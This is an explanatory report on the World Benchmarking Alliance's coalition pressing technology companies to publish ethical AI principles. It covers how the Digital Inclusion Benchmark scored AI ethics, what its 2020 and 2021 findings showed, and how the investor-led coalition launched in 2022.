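# The World Benchmarking Alliance's coalition on ethical AI: its origins in the Digital Inclusion Benchmark and its launch in 2022

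## The World Benchmarking Alliance and its ranking of technology companies

The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI is a group of investors and civil society organisations that presses large technology companies to publish the principles they follow when they build and use artificial intelligence. The non-profit World Benchmarking Alliance (2022), or WBA, announced the coalition's creation on 27 September 2022, with the asset managers Fidelity International and Boston Common Asset Management as lead investors. The coalition was a response to WBA's ranking of 150 influential digital companies, which found that only 20 disclosed any commitment to ethical AI. The civil society members cited this figure in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Joint Statement on the Responsible and Ethically beneficial design, development and use* of AI.

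Ethical AI principles here are a company's published rules for developing and using AI, for example on bias, privacy or human oversight. The coalition asks companies for them through collective engagement, in which several shareholders approach a company together, by letter or in a meeting, and urge it to change a policy. PRI, a network of investors that promotes responsible investment, gave the coalition an award for this work (PRI, 2025). According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *All you need to know about the Collective Impact Coalition*, the campaign was first called the Collective Impact Coalition for Digital Inclusion. That name reflects the source of the finding, a ranking about who benefits from digital technology, in which AI was a small part.

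### A league table for the Sustainable Development Goals

In 2015, 193 countries adopted the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals for 2030 that range from ending poverty to protecting the climate. Much of the investment and technology the goals require has to come from companies, but it was hard to tell which companies were helping. In January 2017 the Business and Sustainable Development Commission, a group of business and civil society leaders, recommended "league tables" that would compare companies within a sector. It wanted an independent, non-political institution to run them, so that neither companies nor governments would have a conflict of interest.

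Three organisations took up the idea: Aviva, a British insurer; Index Initiative, an Amsterdam non-profit that developed company benchmarks; and the United Nations Foundation, a charity that raises support for the UN's work. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's report on its founding consultation (2018), the British government's development department introduced Aviva to Index Initiative. From September 2017 the partners held roundtables in ten cities and ran three online surveys, with money from the Danish, Dutch and British governments. The largest survey drew 9,865 people in 145 countries, but they were not representative of the world's population. More than 5,000 responses came from a campaign in China, and two thirds of the respondents were between 15 and 24. The partners announced the new institution in New York on 24 September 2018, the day before the UN General Assembly's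 general debate began (Aviva, *World Benchmarking Alliance launches*, 2018).

WBA gives its benchmarks away and relies on grants. At the launch, Devex, a news outlet on international development, reported that Aviva and several governments, including Britain's, would fund the work. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists €12.85 million in funding secured in 2025, about a third from governments and two thirds from private philanthropy. The IKEA Foundation contributed almost €4 million of that year's grant income and the Dutch foreign ministry €3.6 million, while neither Aviva nor the British government appears in the list of grants. WBA's dependence on a few donors left it exposed when aid budgets and American philanthropy contracted in 2025. That year 49 staff left, and WBA set a 2026 budget of €8.9 million, down from the €14.4 million it spent in 2025.

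Aviva is also one of the companies WBA assesses, which conflicts slightly with the commission's call for independence. However, the technology ranking does not cover insurers, so the overlap does not directly affect the AI finding.

### Why a ranking should change anything

The founders expected companies to compete for better rankings. Mark Wilson, then Aviva's chief executive, wanted to "turn the SDGs into a corporate competitive sport" by publishing comparable data and ranking companies so that they would race each other to the top. IISD (2018), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, also referred to a race to the top in its account of the launch. Companies could not opt out of being ranked, and different groups would put different kinds of pressure on them. Investors could use the scores to question a company's management, campaigners could hold it to a public standard,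 governments could look for partners, and consumers could decide where to spend. Pauliina Murphy, who worked on the project at Aviva, expected change to start before any ranking appeared, through the conversations an assessment would prompt between companies and investors.

In 2018, the idea that benchmarks could drive change was more a belief than a finding. The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) says in its timeline of the founding that "a common belief" in this idea brought the partners together, but it gives no test of that belief. Later experience partly supports it. When WBA published results for 2,000 companies in January 2026, the assessed companies that shared them most widely on social media were Telefónica, Bayer, HP and Eni. All four had finished in the top five of a benchmark, so leading companies do advertise a good rank. But only 594 of the 2,000 companies engaged with WBA during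 2025, even though WBA counts a company as engaged if it just opened its draft assessment. The Chinese technology group Alibaba, which WBA has ranked since 2020, first engaged directly in 2025.

WBA now concedes that some companies "require external pressure to act". Its current theory of change has three routes. Companies learn from their scorecards and from peers; investors, campaigners and others put pressure on companies that hold back; and WBA works with the UN and standard-setters to turn expectations into norms. The AI coalition belongs to the second route, and its existence suggests WBA recognised that publishing a ranking had not been enough.

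### Which companies, and why those

The SDG2000 is WBA's list of the 2,000 companies it judges most influential for achieving the Sustainable Development Goals. WBA considers more than size when choosing them. It borrowed the idea of a "keystone actor" from researchers at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, who applied it in 2015 to transnational corporations in marine ecosystems. Like a keystone species, which affects its habitat out of proportion to its numbers, a keystone company has a disproportionate effect on its industry.

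WBA selects companies using five criteria. It looks for companies that dominate the revenue or volume of a sector, control a globally important segment of production or services, connect systems across the world through subsidiaries and supply chains, influence global governance, or have a global footprint, especially in developing countries. In a consultation draft of the technology methodology, the World Benchmarking Alliance (2020) explained how it had applied these criteria to digital companies. For the first, it considered user numbers, internet traffic and capital raised as well as revenue, because a young platform can matter long before it earns much. It included makers of chips and other components under the second, and counted involvement in technical standards bodies in a company's favour under the fourth. For the fifth, it included the leading mobile operators in the world's ten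 most populous countries, eight of them developing countries.

The first list includes companies as different as Apple, with revenue of $260 billion in 2019, and Jumia, an online retailer headquartered in Nigeria with revenue of $180 million. It does not include OpenAI. The AI developers assessed in 2020 were large, established companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu, for which AI was one activity among many.

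WBA sorted the SDG2000 by what it called seven systems transformations, the changes it thought necessary to put society and the economy on a sustainable path:

- food and agriculture
- decarbonisation and energy
- the circular economy
- digital
- urban
- financial
- social

WBA planned to assess each company on the transformations relevant to its business, and every company on the social transformation, which covers matters such as human rights and equality. It used this framework throughout the period in which the AI coalition took shape. In 2025 WBA stopped organising its work this way, dissolved the seven teams and began to develop a single assessment of companies' plans on climate, nature and social issues, with AI as a theme that cuts across them.

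### The Digital Inclusion Benchmark

WBA built the Digital Inclusion Benchmark for the digital transformation. World Benchmarking Alliance's *The Methodologies for the Digital Inclusion Benchmarks (2020-2023)* (2020) dates the final methodology to 16 April 2020. The benchmark has 16 indicators, four in each of four measurement areas.

| Measurement area | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Access | Contribution to digital access; inclusion of women and girls; access for diverse users; disclosure of direct economic contribution |
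| Skills | Support for basic, intermediate and technical digital skills; school connectivity |
| Use | Senior responsibility for cybersecurity; response to security incidents; handling of personal data; reduction of digital risks and harms |
| Innovation | Open innovation; support for start-ups and innovation hubs; big data for sustainable development; inclusive and ethical research and development |

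The four areas carry equal weight, as do the indicators within them, so each of the 16 indicators is worth 6.25% of the total score. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark Methodology report* (2020) justifies the equal weighting on the grounds that no empirical evidence suggested one indicator mattered more than another. AI ethics shares the last indicator in the table with workforce diversity, so it could have little effect on a company's overall ranking. WBA later announced that general social indicators would make up 20% of the score from 2022, which would reduce the weight of each original indicator to 5%.

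The benchmark divides companies into three groups. The first edition, in 2020, covered 100 companies: 23 in hardware, from chipmakers to phone brands; 40 in telecommunications; and 37 in IT services, a broad class that includes software, cloud computing, social media, online shops and ride-hailing apps. WBA assigns a company active in several fields to the group where it earns most of its revenue. Under the same indicator, WBA may apply different criteria to different groups, for example to a chipmaker and a social network. The second edition, in 2021, added 50 companies. WBA had intended to publish every year, but the third edition came in 2023, bringing the total to 200 companies.

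### One round of assessment

Each round of the ranking takes most of a year. For the edition due in March 2023, the timetable in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *FAQ* began with a webinar for companies in May 2022. From July to December, analysts gathered evidence from public sources such as annual reports, sustainability reports, codes of conduct and company websites, and used it to fill in a questionnaire and draft a scorecard for each company. They could generally count a subsidiary's activities when assessing access and skills, but for use and innovation, which include AI ethics, they generally looked for practices that apply across the whole corporation.

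In January the companies received the drafts and had a month to correct them or add evidence. WBA then reviewed the replies and asked companies to clarify anything unclear. Under the 2020 methodology, several analysts check each score for consistency. Companies see their final scorecards shortly before WBA publishes them with the ranking. A company that doesn't take part is still scored, using only public evidence, but can't influence or appeal its score.

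WBA scores companies only on public evidence. The January 2020 draft would have let companies submit confidential documents for some indicators under a non-disclosure agreement, but the final methodology treats everything a company supplies as public, and WBA now refuses such agreements. Missing information scores zero because, WBA reasoned, at least one company already publishes each item it looks for, so not disclosing an item shows a lack of transparency.

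Together these rules mean that the benchmark mainly measures what companies disclose, and measures their conduct only indirectly. A company with strict internal rules on AI that it has never published gets the same zero as a company with no rules. A company that publishes a statement on its website gets credit even if its engineers have not read it. WBA says that it designed the indicators to go beyond policies to performance, and some do ask for evidence of actual programmes, but the evidence for a published principle is the text itself. The 20 companies counted out of 150 are therefore those that had made some public statement. Language may also affect the count, because WBA prefers documents in English and makes an explicit allowance only for Chinese.

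The same rules give a campaign something practical to ask for, since any company can publish a document and outsiders can check whether it has. Oji Holdings, a Japanese paper manufacturer in another of WBA's benchmarks, responded to its early results in 2025 by offering to revise and translate its policy documents to fit the indicators. That is the first response one would expect to a system that scores documents, though a sceptic would call it paperwork.

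### Why a benchmark about inclusion covered AI

Digital inclusion began as a concern among policymakers in the late 1990s about the divide between people who had a computer or an internet connection and people who did not. WBA argued in its consultation draft that this focus on equipment was too narrow. It gave the example of One Laptop per Child, a project to distribute cheap computers to children in developing countries, which reached far fewer of them than its backers had hoped. People also need skills, reasons to trust the technology, and products designed with them in mind. This last need is why a benchmark about inclusion covers a company's research and development.

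One of the 13 indicators in the January 2020 draft measured whether a company had ways of making its research and development inclusive. WBA named AI there as a "frontier technology" and worried about how its benefits were distributed, because too much product development took place in rich countries, with too little thought for disabled people and other marginalised groups. The indicator did not mention ethics. By April, after a public consultation and a final review by outside experts, it had become "inclusive and ethical research and development".

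WBA gave brief reasons for widening the indicator. It said AI had "immense potential" to solve major problems, but could also threaten jobs, endanger privacy and increase discrimination. Discrimination is the risk most clearly related to inclusion, since a biased system shuts out people whom other systems already disadvantage. Privacy is related because it affects trust, which WBA regards as one of the most critical influences on whether people use digital technology at all. Job losses are less directly related to digital inclusion, and WBA did not explain the connection. Elsewhere in the methodology, it cited evidence that AI was deepening gender inequality and said that a handful of countries held most of the technical expertise.

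WBA concluded that companies had to move from ethical design principles to practice, a conclusion that assumed they already had principles. Its examples of good practice were a diverse technical staff, research laboratories in different countries, consultation with an internal ethics body, and dialogue with outsiders about the consequences of a product's design. The examples did not include a published set of AI principles. WBA left the exact scoring criteria to a separate document, which it planned to revise every year.

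## How the 2020 and 2021 editions scored AI ethics, and what they found

WBA scored AI ethics under the last of its 16 indicators, I.4, "inclusive and ethical research and development" (R&D). In the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark Scoring guidelines*, written for the first edition, WBA split each indicator into elements whose points add up to 2. It split I.4 as follows:

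| What the company does | Points |
|---|---|
| Publishes the number of women in its workforce | 0.125 |
| Publishes the number of women in technical, engineering or R&D jobs | 0.5 |
| Discloses some information about where its R&D facilities are | 0.125 |
| Discloses all its R&D locations outside its home country | 0.5 |
| Has a committee or other governing body responsible for ethics | 0.25 |
| Considers ethics in R&D | 0.25 |
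| Aligns those considerations with ethical AI frameworks | 0.25 |

Staff figures and laboratory locations make up 1.25 of the 2 points, and ethics makes up 0.75. A company that disclosed all its staff figures and laboratory locations but had no ethics policy would therefore outscore one that met all three ethics criteria and disclosed nothing else. Only the 0.25 for ethical AI frameworks is specific to AI.

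WBA said little about what counted as such a framework, citing only FAT/ML, a group of researchers concerned with fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. In its questionnaire, WBA asked companies whether their ethical considerations for AI research included those three qualities, and asked them to describe the considerations they followed. Neither the criterion nor the question required a company to have written principles of its own, although WBA later reported the result as the number of companies with principles.

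The first edition also did not assess quality. WBA explained that it scored whether companies made commitments or carried out activities, and used figures only to confirm that a company disclosed them. Among 22 American companies, women held between 14% and 35% of technical jobs, and a company at either end of that range earned the same half point for publishing its figure. Similarly, a detailed AI policy and a short list of values each earned 0.25 points.

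### What AI principles were worth in the ranking

The four areas, and the four indicators in each, count equally, and WBA multiplied the final score by 50 to express it out of 100. The AI element was therefore worth:

0.25 ÷ 4 ÷ 4 × 50 ≈ 0.8 points out of 100

The three ethics elements together were worth about 2.3 points. An active account on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, earned 0.25 under another innovation indicator, the same as following an ethical AI framework.

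For some hardware makers and data centre operators that do not sell to consumers, WBA could leave an irrelevant indicator out of the average, which gave the other indicators in the same area more weight. It specified this for the indicator on disabled users and suggested it might do the same for child safety. It made no such exception under innovation, so I.4 kept its weight for every company.

A company could rank high without AI principles. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark 2020 Synthesis Report* (2020) lists the companies that followed AI ethics guidelines, and three of the overall top ten are missing from it: the Philippine telecommunications company PLDT (fourth), Cisco (sixth) and HP (joint eighth). Only Orange and Microsoft scored higher than Cisco on innovation, the area that includes AI ethics. SAP and IBM both had AI principles but ranked 34th and 38th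 overall.

An extra 0.8 points would not have moved PLDT or Cisco up the ranking. Verizon came joint 11th without AI principles, and going by the published area scores, the extra points would have moved it past Samsung into the top ten. So the ranking gave companies some reward for publishing AI principles, but mainly those just behind a rival.

### The 2020 finding: 16 of 100

WBA published the first edition on 1 December 2020. It found that 55 of the 100 companies had a senior body overseeing ethics (the report's main text gives 56). Many of these bodies dealt with bribery, corruption and harassment and had not extended their policies to research. Only 30 companies considered ethics in R&D, and 16 of those had adopted ethical AI principles. Yet most of the 100 companies used AI widely, according to WBA's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark launches* (2020).

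The 16 were unevenly spread across industries and regions:

| Group | Companies in the benchmark | With AI principles |
|---|---|---|
| **By industry** | | |
| Telecommunications | 40 | 9 |
| Hardware | 23 | 3 |
| Software and IT services | 37 | 4 |
| **By headquarters** | | |
| Europe | 15 | 9 |
| United States | 38 | 4 |
| Asia, excluding China | 20 | 2 |
| China | 16 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 11 | 1 |

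The four software and IT services companies were Alphabet, IBM, Microsoft and SAP. The 84 companies without principles included Amazon, Facebook, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance, Apple and the chipmaker Nvidia. They also included businesses with a much less obvious role in AI, such as Digital Realty Trust, which runs data centres. WBA had no "not applicable" category for the AI element, so it gave all 84 a zero.

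Telecommunications companies appear to do best, mostly because of the European operators. Six of the 11 European operators had AI principles, compared with three of the 29 elsewhere. One likely reason is that an expert group set up by the European Commission had published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019, which gave European companies a ready-made text to support.

Of the 16 companies that WBA found had "adopted ethical AI principles", 11 had written their own, such as Microsoft's AI principles or Samsung's principles for AI ethics. WBA listed Ericsson, Nokia, Orange and Telenor because they endorsed the EU guidelines, and Telstra because it was working with the Australian government to pilot a national framework. The finding is therefore accurate only in a broad sense.

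It is debatable which definition is better. A company that endorses an outside standard accepts rules it cannot quietly rewrite, but it may also avoid the work of deciding how those rules apply to its products. WBA later chose the narrower definition. Its research guidance on Wikirate, an open platform for data on companies, requires a company to develop the principles itself and does not accept an annual or sustainability report as the place to publish them. WBA has also lowered the 2020 figure, saying in slides on the 2023 edition that 14 companies had publicly available AI principles in the first benchmark.

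### The 2021 finding: 20 of 150

WBA released the second edition on 7 December 2021 at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. WBA's *Enthusiastic about AI benefits, the industry is failing to consider the risks* reported that "just 20 out of 150" companies in that edition committed to publicly available principles for ethical AI. WBA called the number "chilling" given the evidence on facial recognition and on algorithms that spread inflammatory content. It also complained that many companies had spent pages on the benefits of AI while few seemed concerned about the risks.

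The World Benchmarking Alliance's press release, *Apple, Cisco, and Samsung jump up the rankings* (2021), led with those three companies' rise into the top five and left out the figure of 20. It mentioned AI ethics only to praise the three highest-ranked companies, Telefónica, Orange and Telstra, for practices that included the "application of trustworthy artificial intelligence".

It is hard to tell from the published scores which other companies were among the 20. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *2021 Digital Inclusion Benchmark data set* gives each company's score by indicator, and the AI result cannot always be worked out from that score. Under the 2020 rules, for example, a company that scored 1.75 out of 2 on I.4 might have lacked AI principles, or it might have had them but lacked an ethics committee.

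The figure was also slightly out of date when it appeared, because the data referred to the 2020 financial year for most companies, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *2021 Digital Inclusion Benchmark Scoring Guidelines*. A company that first published AI principles in the autumn of 2021 could have been among the 130.

Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported that fewer than 10% of the companies had committed to international standards for ethical AI, and that most had written voluntary guidelines of their own. "Most" can only mean most of the companies that had made a commitment, since 130 had made none. Tech Monitor also reported that just over 5% of companies passed the benchmark with a score above 50%, but WBA reported 27 passes in its press release, or about 18%, so the article should be read with some caution.

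### Did the share of companies with principles fall?

The share of companies with AI principles fell from 16% in 2020 to 13% in 2021. WBA had added 50 companies to the benchmark in between, so the fall does not show that companies were abandoning their principles.

If all 16 companies counted as having AI principles in the first edition were still counted in the second, then at most four of the 50 newcomers had them (8% or less), and the share among the original 100 was between 16% and 20%. In that case, the original group's share held steady or rose, and the newcomers lowered the overall average. This would not be surprising, since WBA had described its first 100 companies as the most influential in the industry, and the additions probably came from further down its list. But the original group's share could also have fallen. If eight newcomers had principles, only 12 of the original companies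 did, so at least four must have dropped out of the count. The totals alone are not enough to tell which happened, though it would be odd for several companies to withdraw their AI principles within a year.

A fair test would follow the same companies from one edition to the next. WBA did this for overall scores in 2023, reporting that the average for the 150 companies in the previous edition had risen from 33 to 36 out of 100. It did not present the 2021 AI finding this way.

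It is also unclear whether WBA applied the same test in both years. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Methodology for the 2020, 2021 and 2023 Digital Inclusion Benchmark* covers all three editions, and the 2021 edition kept the 16 indicators and four areas. But WBA had planned to revise the elements every year, so the AI element could have changed under the same I.4 heading. WBA's wording did change, from giving points for aligning with ethical AI frameworks in 2020 to counting commitments to "publicly available principles" in 2021. Orange and Telstra had both earned credit in 2020 by supporting an outside framework, and WBA's praise for them in 2021 suggests that such support may still have counted. However, they could have written their own principles by then.

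Other scores changed a lot between the editions. Telstra fell from 87% to 69%, while Telefónica rose from 81% to 90%. Changes to AI scoring cannot explain Telstra's fall, because I.4 was worth only 6.25 points in total. Either Telstra disclosed much less in other areas or WBA judged some of its disclosures differently.

WBA's figures contain small discrepancies. The 2021 press release lists 27 companies that passed and 128 that failed, which makes 155 rather than 150, and its percentages also fit a total of 155. The share of companies with AI principles would be 13% with either total.

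The original figures suggest that about one in seven large technology companies had a public commitment on AI ethics that WBA could find, but they don't reliably show how that share changed.

### What a count of published principles can measure

The count includes only companies whose AI principles WBA could find. In 2020, 47 of the 100 companies responded to WBA's request for data, and 13 of them (28%) were on the list of companies with AI principles. Only three of the 53 that did not respond were on it: Alphabet, AT&T and IBM. Companies that responded could point analysts to documents they might otherwise have missed, so the count may have been too low for the rest. It is just as plausible that companies willing to answer a questionnaire are also more willing to publish a policy.

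The overall ranking also suggests that the companies with AI principles were generally open. All 16 were in the top 38, and an element worth 0.8 points could not have put them there, so they must have disclosed a lot of other things as well. Limited disclosure also makes China's zero harder to interpret. Only four of the 16 Chinese companies had been publishing environmental and social reports for some time, and only three responded to WBA. Its analysts therefore had less to read, which made it harder to tell a company with no AI policy from one whose policy they had not seen.

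Two cases in WBA's 2020 report show that even a perfect count would reveal little about how companies behave. IBM stopped selling its facial recognition software and cited its published Principles of Trust and Transparency when explaining the decision. Amazon stopped police from using its facial recognition technology for a year, after protests in the United States over racial injustice. Both companies restricted the same kind of product, although only IBM was on WBA's list. IBM's case does suggest that published principles can help a company justify a difficult decision, but IBM's principles are not enough to show why it acted.

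The count also treats very different documents as equal. Alphabet's principles ruled out AI for weapons, for surveillance that violates international norms, and for technologies likely to cause overall harm. WBA singled this out as going further than the others, but gave Alphabet the same 0.25 that Telstra received for taking part in a pilot. Isedua Oribhabor of Access Now, a digital rights group, objected to letting companies write their own rules. She told Tech Monitor that a set of AI principles "doesn't hold a lot of weight" if it differs from everyone else's, and that companies should start from international human rights standards, which have existed for decades. Her criticism is an argument against WBA's later decision to credit only principles that a company has developed itself.

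Later evidence supports the worry that companies can adopt AI principles without much visible change in practice. The World Benchmarking Alliance (2025) found that AI principles were becoming more common but that details of how companies implemented them "remain elusive". The news outlet Sustainable Investor reported on a WBA analysis of 200 technology companies, which found that 38% published AI principles and none published the results of a human rights impact assessment, a structured study of how a company's products or operations affect people's rights.

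Publishing principles still has some value, because it gives investors and campaigners a text to quote when a company's conduct falls short. Outside pressure can also realistically get companies to publish, as the other half of I.4 shows. Many American technology companies used to treat figures on the diversity of their staff as a trade secret, even though they had to report them to the government. After a growing number of freedom of information requests, many began to publish them, which WBA described as herd behaviour. By 2020, 22 of the 38 American companies in the benchmark disclosed how many women they employed in technical jobs.

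The jobs changed much more slowly. Women held an average of 23% of technical positions at those 22 companies, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a year. WBA estimated that equality would take another 25 years. It could estimate this because the companies had published a figure that outsiders could track over time, which a statement of AI principles does not provide.

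## How the finding became a coalition

WBA created the format for its AI campaign, the Collective Impact Coalition, in 2021, between the first and second editions of the benchmark. It complained in *Introducing WBA's Collective Impact Coalitions*, an invitation to an event on 26 May, that its allies often worked separately, with no common language or agreement on where to focus. WBA then had more than 200 allies, including investors, charities and research institutes. It wanted each coalition to gather some of them around a single issue from its benchmarks.

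WBA's coalitions follow three steps: prioritise, mobilise and execute. WBA chooses an issue from its research, then agrees a goal with its allies and settles who will do what. Members then take action, work with leading companies and "hold laggards to account". WBA planned to start coalitions on digital, social and food issues during 2021, but the digital one took longer. It focused on the 130 companies that the 2021 benchmark had found without a public commitment to ethical AI.

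Any organisation that can show a commitment to action on ethical AI can join for free, except "real-economy companies", meaning businesses outside finance. Technology companies therefore cannot be members.

### From April to September 2022

Investors acted first, publishing a statement in April 2022 that asked technology companies to commit to ethical AI principles. On 14 April, WBA held a workshop on the subject at the WSIS Forum, an annual UN conference on the information society. The programme for the workshop, ITU's *Multi-stakeholder collaboration for responsible and ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists speakers from the Ethos Foundation, a Swiss shareholder group, and EthicsGrade, a British firm that rates companies on digital ethics. Both organisations later joined the coalition. The third outside speaker, Toshikazu Imada of Sony, was leading the company's work to add AI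 ethics checks to its quality management for electronics.

In its notice for the workshop, *Multi-stakeholder collaboration for responsible and ethical artificial intelligence* (2022), WBA warned that companies without ethical AI principles were bringing about a future in which people would have less agency and might lose their jobs, though a count of published documents could not support that claim.

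On 7 June WBA held another session at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Driving corporate action towards responsible and ethical artificial intelligence* (2022), the panel included the coalition's two future lead investors, Fidelity International and Boston Common. 'Gbenga Sesan also spoke. He runs Paradigm Initiative, a Nigerian digital rights group that became one of the coalition's civil society members.

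In August WBA began writing to the 130 companies. By the launch, seven had replied, or about 5%. WBA called these "immediate responses" but did not name the companies or describe their answers, so the replies may have been anything from a promise to a simple acknowledgement. The companies had at most eight weeks to reply, so the 5% is a poor guide to how many would eventually engage.

The civil society members published their own statement in September. The coalition launched on the 27th at a roundtable held alongside the UN General Assembly. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Launch event for the Collective Impact Coalition for digital inclusion* (2022) lists among the speakers Tara Denham of Canada's foreign ministry, Louise Piffaut of Aviva Investors and Caitlin Kraft-Buchman of Women at the Table, a Geneva-based group that works on gender equality. The Alliance's *Augmenting Ethical AI*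 (2023) records that Cisco, SoftBank and the New Zealand operator Spark also took part. Investors had started approaching companies together by then, so the format's second and third steps overlapped.

The coalition set itself three aims:

- to raise awareness of the importance of responsible and ethical AI
- to increase understanding of the current situation and of the best existing practice
- to improve technology companies' commitment to ethical AI

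Only the third aim had an obvious measure, the number of companies with a public commitment. WBA planned to work on it through 2022 and 2023, focusing on the 130 companies.

### How many members it had

Accounts of the coalition's size at launch differ. WBA said in its press release that the coalition had 39 members, including 29 financial institutions with $6.3 trillion of assets under management. A week later, ESG Investor's *Tech Giants Under Pressure to Commit to Ethical AI* gave the same number of institutions but put their assets at $6.2 trillion. WBA's later reports, including *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), describe a larger founding group.

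| Account of the launch | Investors | Civil society groups | All members | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBA, September 2022 | 29 | not given | 39 | $6.3 trillion |
| ESG Investor, the following week | 29 | not given | not given | $6.2 trillion |
| WBA, September 2023 | 33 | 12 | 45 | $6.9 trillion |
| PRI, 2025 | 32 | 12 | 44 | $6.9 trillion |
| WBA, December 2025 | 32 | not given | 44 | $6.9 trillion |

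Most likely, a few organisations joined soon after the launch and WBA later counted them as founders. The investor figures fit this explanation. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Investor Statement on Ethical AI* (2022), dated July, gives a total of $6.3 trillion. The statement's web page gives $6.9 trillion but still dates its list of participants to July 2022, so WBA seems to have updated the total but not the date. The difference between 32 and 33 investors may be a counting error, since the 2023 report gives 33 investors at launch and 34 a year later but names only 32. The press release is the best source for the day of the launch because WBA wrote it at the time, but it does not make clear whether the two lead investors are among the 29.

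The trillions are the total assets these firms manage, and shares in the 130 companies are only a part of them. Under the rules in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI* (2024), an investor meeting a company may claim to represent only the money it is responsible for, not the coalition's full assets. A company's management therefore meets a handful of its own shareholders, whose influence depends on how many shares they hold.

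A long membership list can also make a campaign look stronger than it is. The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) interviewed its own staff and some participants for *Mobilising multi-stakeholder networks for corporate accountability through our Collective Impact Coalitions (CICs)* (2025), a review of all its coalitions. It found that as coalitions grow, some members do less and leave the work to others. Some interviewees preferred a smaller group whose members were all committed.

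### Whether it was the first

WBA called the group "the first multi-stakeholder coalition on ethical artificial intelligence" in its press release, which is not literally true. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and it soon admitted universities and civil society groups. In January 2021 the World Economic Forum launched a Global AI Action Alliance, in which more than 100 organisations took part from the start, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The alliance's steering committee included the chief executive of IBM, the head of the International Trade Union Confederation, and representatives of the OECD and UNESCO.

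Investors had also begun to organise around digital technology. In February 2022 the British non-profit Creating Future Us (2022) announced a network of asset managers and owners that would press companies on issues such as data use and machine learning algorithms. Two of its members, the Church Commissioners for England and the Ethos Foundation, later joined WBA's coalition. The network consisted only of investors, so it does not contradict WBA's claim, but it shows that others already had the idea.

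WBA's coalition may well have been the first to bring investors and civil society together to demand AI principles from companies. This narrower claim is more plausible, but WBA did not put it that way, and the law firm DLA Piper (2022), which attended the launch and announced that it was participating, called the group simply "a multi-stakeholder coalition". Technology companies helped to run both of the earlier alliances, whereas WBA's coalition excludes them and exists to put pressure on them. That difference matters to campaigners such as the digital rights group Access Now, which left the Partnership on AI in 2020 because it had not seen membership change the companies' attitudes.

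### Two statements with one request

The investors and the civil society groups published separate statements, which share so much wording that one must have been a draft for the other. Both start from the benchmark's figure of 20 companies out of 150. They list bias and discrimination, invasion of privacy, denial of rights, and unexplainable or unsafe results as the main dangers, and connect ethical AI to the Sustainable Development Goals.

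Most of the investors who signed were asset managers, including HSBC Asset Management, Schroders and Robeco, but church investors such as the Church Commissioners also signed. The second statement came from a looser group of civil society organisations, think tanks, academics and consultancies. WBA's 2023 list of the coalition's civil society members includes Paradigm Initiative, the Thomson Reuters Foundation and EthicsGrade, which sells data on companies to investors, so the term "civil society" fits some of the members only loosely.

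The investors and the civil society groups differed mainly on who stands to lose. The investors warned that companies that neglect ethical principles risk harming society and damaging their own reputation and revenue. The civil society groups did not mention losses to companies and warned that AI could undo progress already made on the goals. The investors also gave examples of AI's benefits, such as more accurate medical diagnosis and wider access to finance. The civil society groups were less optimistic and wrote that AI could "exponentially scale" harm, while the investors wrote only that it could increase the risk.

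The two groups also differed on what principles have to achieve. The investors worried that companies had not thought their principles through, while the civil society groups worried that companies had not put them into practice throughout the life of an AI system. The civil society groups asked for a "rights-based approach", which would judge a system by its effect on people's rights.

In the end, both groups asked for almost the same thing. The investors asked companies, "as a first step", to disclose a commitment to abide by principles for developing and applying AI ethically. They did not require companies to write their own principles, so endorsing an outside standard would apparently have been enough. The civil society groups wanted the commitment to come from a company's highest level of management. The investors assumed that publishing a commitment would itself show that a company's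 leaders took the issue seriously. That was optimistic, because a communications department can publish principles with little involvement from the board.

### Who does what

WBA identifies the companies that lack principles, gives investors data on each one and updates the count the coalition uses to judge its progress. Fidelity International and Boston Common led the investors and made up the steering committee with WBA. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance (2023), the two firms advised on the campaign's strategy, process and timetable. They also spoke about ethical AI at public events and shared progress and setbacks with the other investors at quarterly meetings.

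Each investor could say which companies it wanted to approach, and the coalition then gave it a lead or supporting role for specific ones. Under terms of reference from January 2024, each company gets a team of no more than five to seven investors. The lead investor writes a plan, arranges the meetings, keeps minutes and reports back, while the others comment on the plan and attend the meetings. If several investors want to lead on the same company, the steering committee considers how much each has invested in it, what contact each has already had with it, and whether each has the staff to do the work.

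WBA does not normally attend these meetings, so the analysts who score a company are partly separated from the shareholders who lobby it. The separation is small, because WBA sits on the steering committee and sent the August letters itself. It also measures the campaign's success with its own benchmark. The meetings are confidential, and investors may not publicly attribute what anyone said in them, so outsiders mostly have to judge the campaign by what companies publish.

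Four questions guided the investors' conversations with companies:

1. How does the company define AI, and what part does AI play in its business and strategy?
2. How does it bring ethical considerations into developing and deploying AI?
3. How does it govern the ethical side of AI, and who is responsible for oversight?
4. Is it considering a public commitment to ethical AI principles, or already preparing one?

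Only the last question is about the coalition's formal request. The other three are about practice, and a company could find them awkward to answer even if it had published its principles years earlier.

Women at the Table led the civil society members, who worked mainly in public, through their statement, events and submissions to international bodies. They were much less involved in pressing individual companies. WBA later explained that it had put investors first because they had the most influence over companies and could change things quickly. It has since tried to involve civil society more, for example by having these groups teach investors how AI affects people. WBA also acknowledges that most members of its coalitions come from richer countries. In the AI coalition, all the investors on the 2023 list came from Europe, North America or Australia, while African groups such as Paradigm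 Initiative were civil society members.

### The argument over a modest first request

Lourdes Montenegro, who led WBA's work on technology companies, defended the limited request in the week after the launch. She told ESG Investor that "we first need to get everyone in the door", and that more specific demands on use and disclosure could come later. The request was easy to explain, anyone could check whether a company had met it, and 29 institutions with different policies could all support it.

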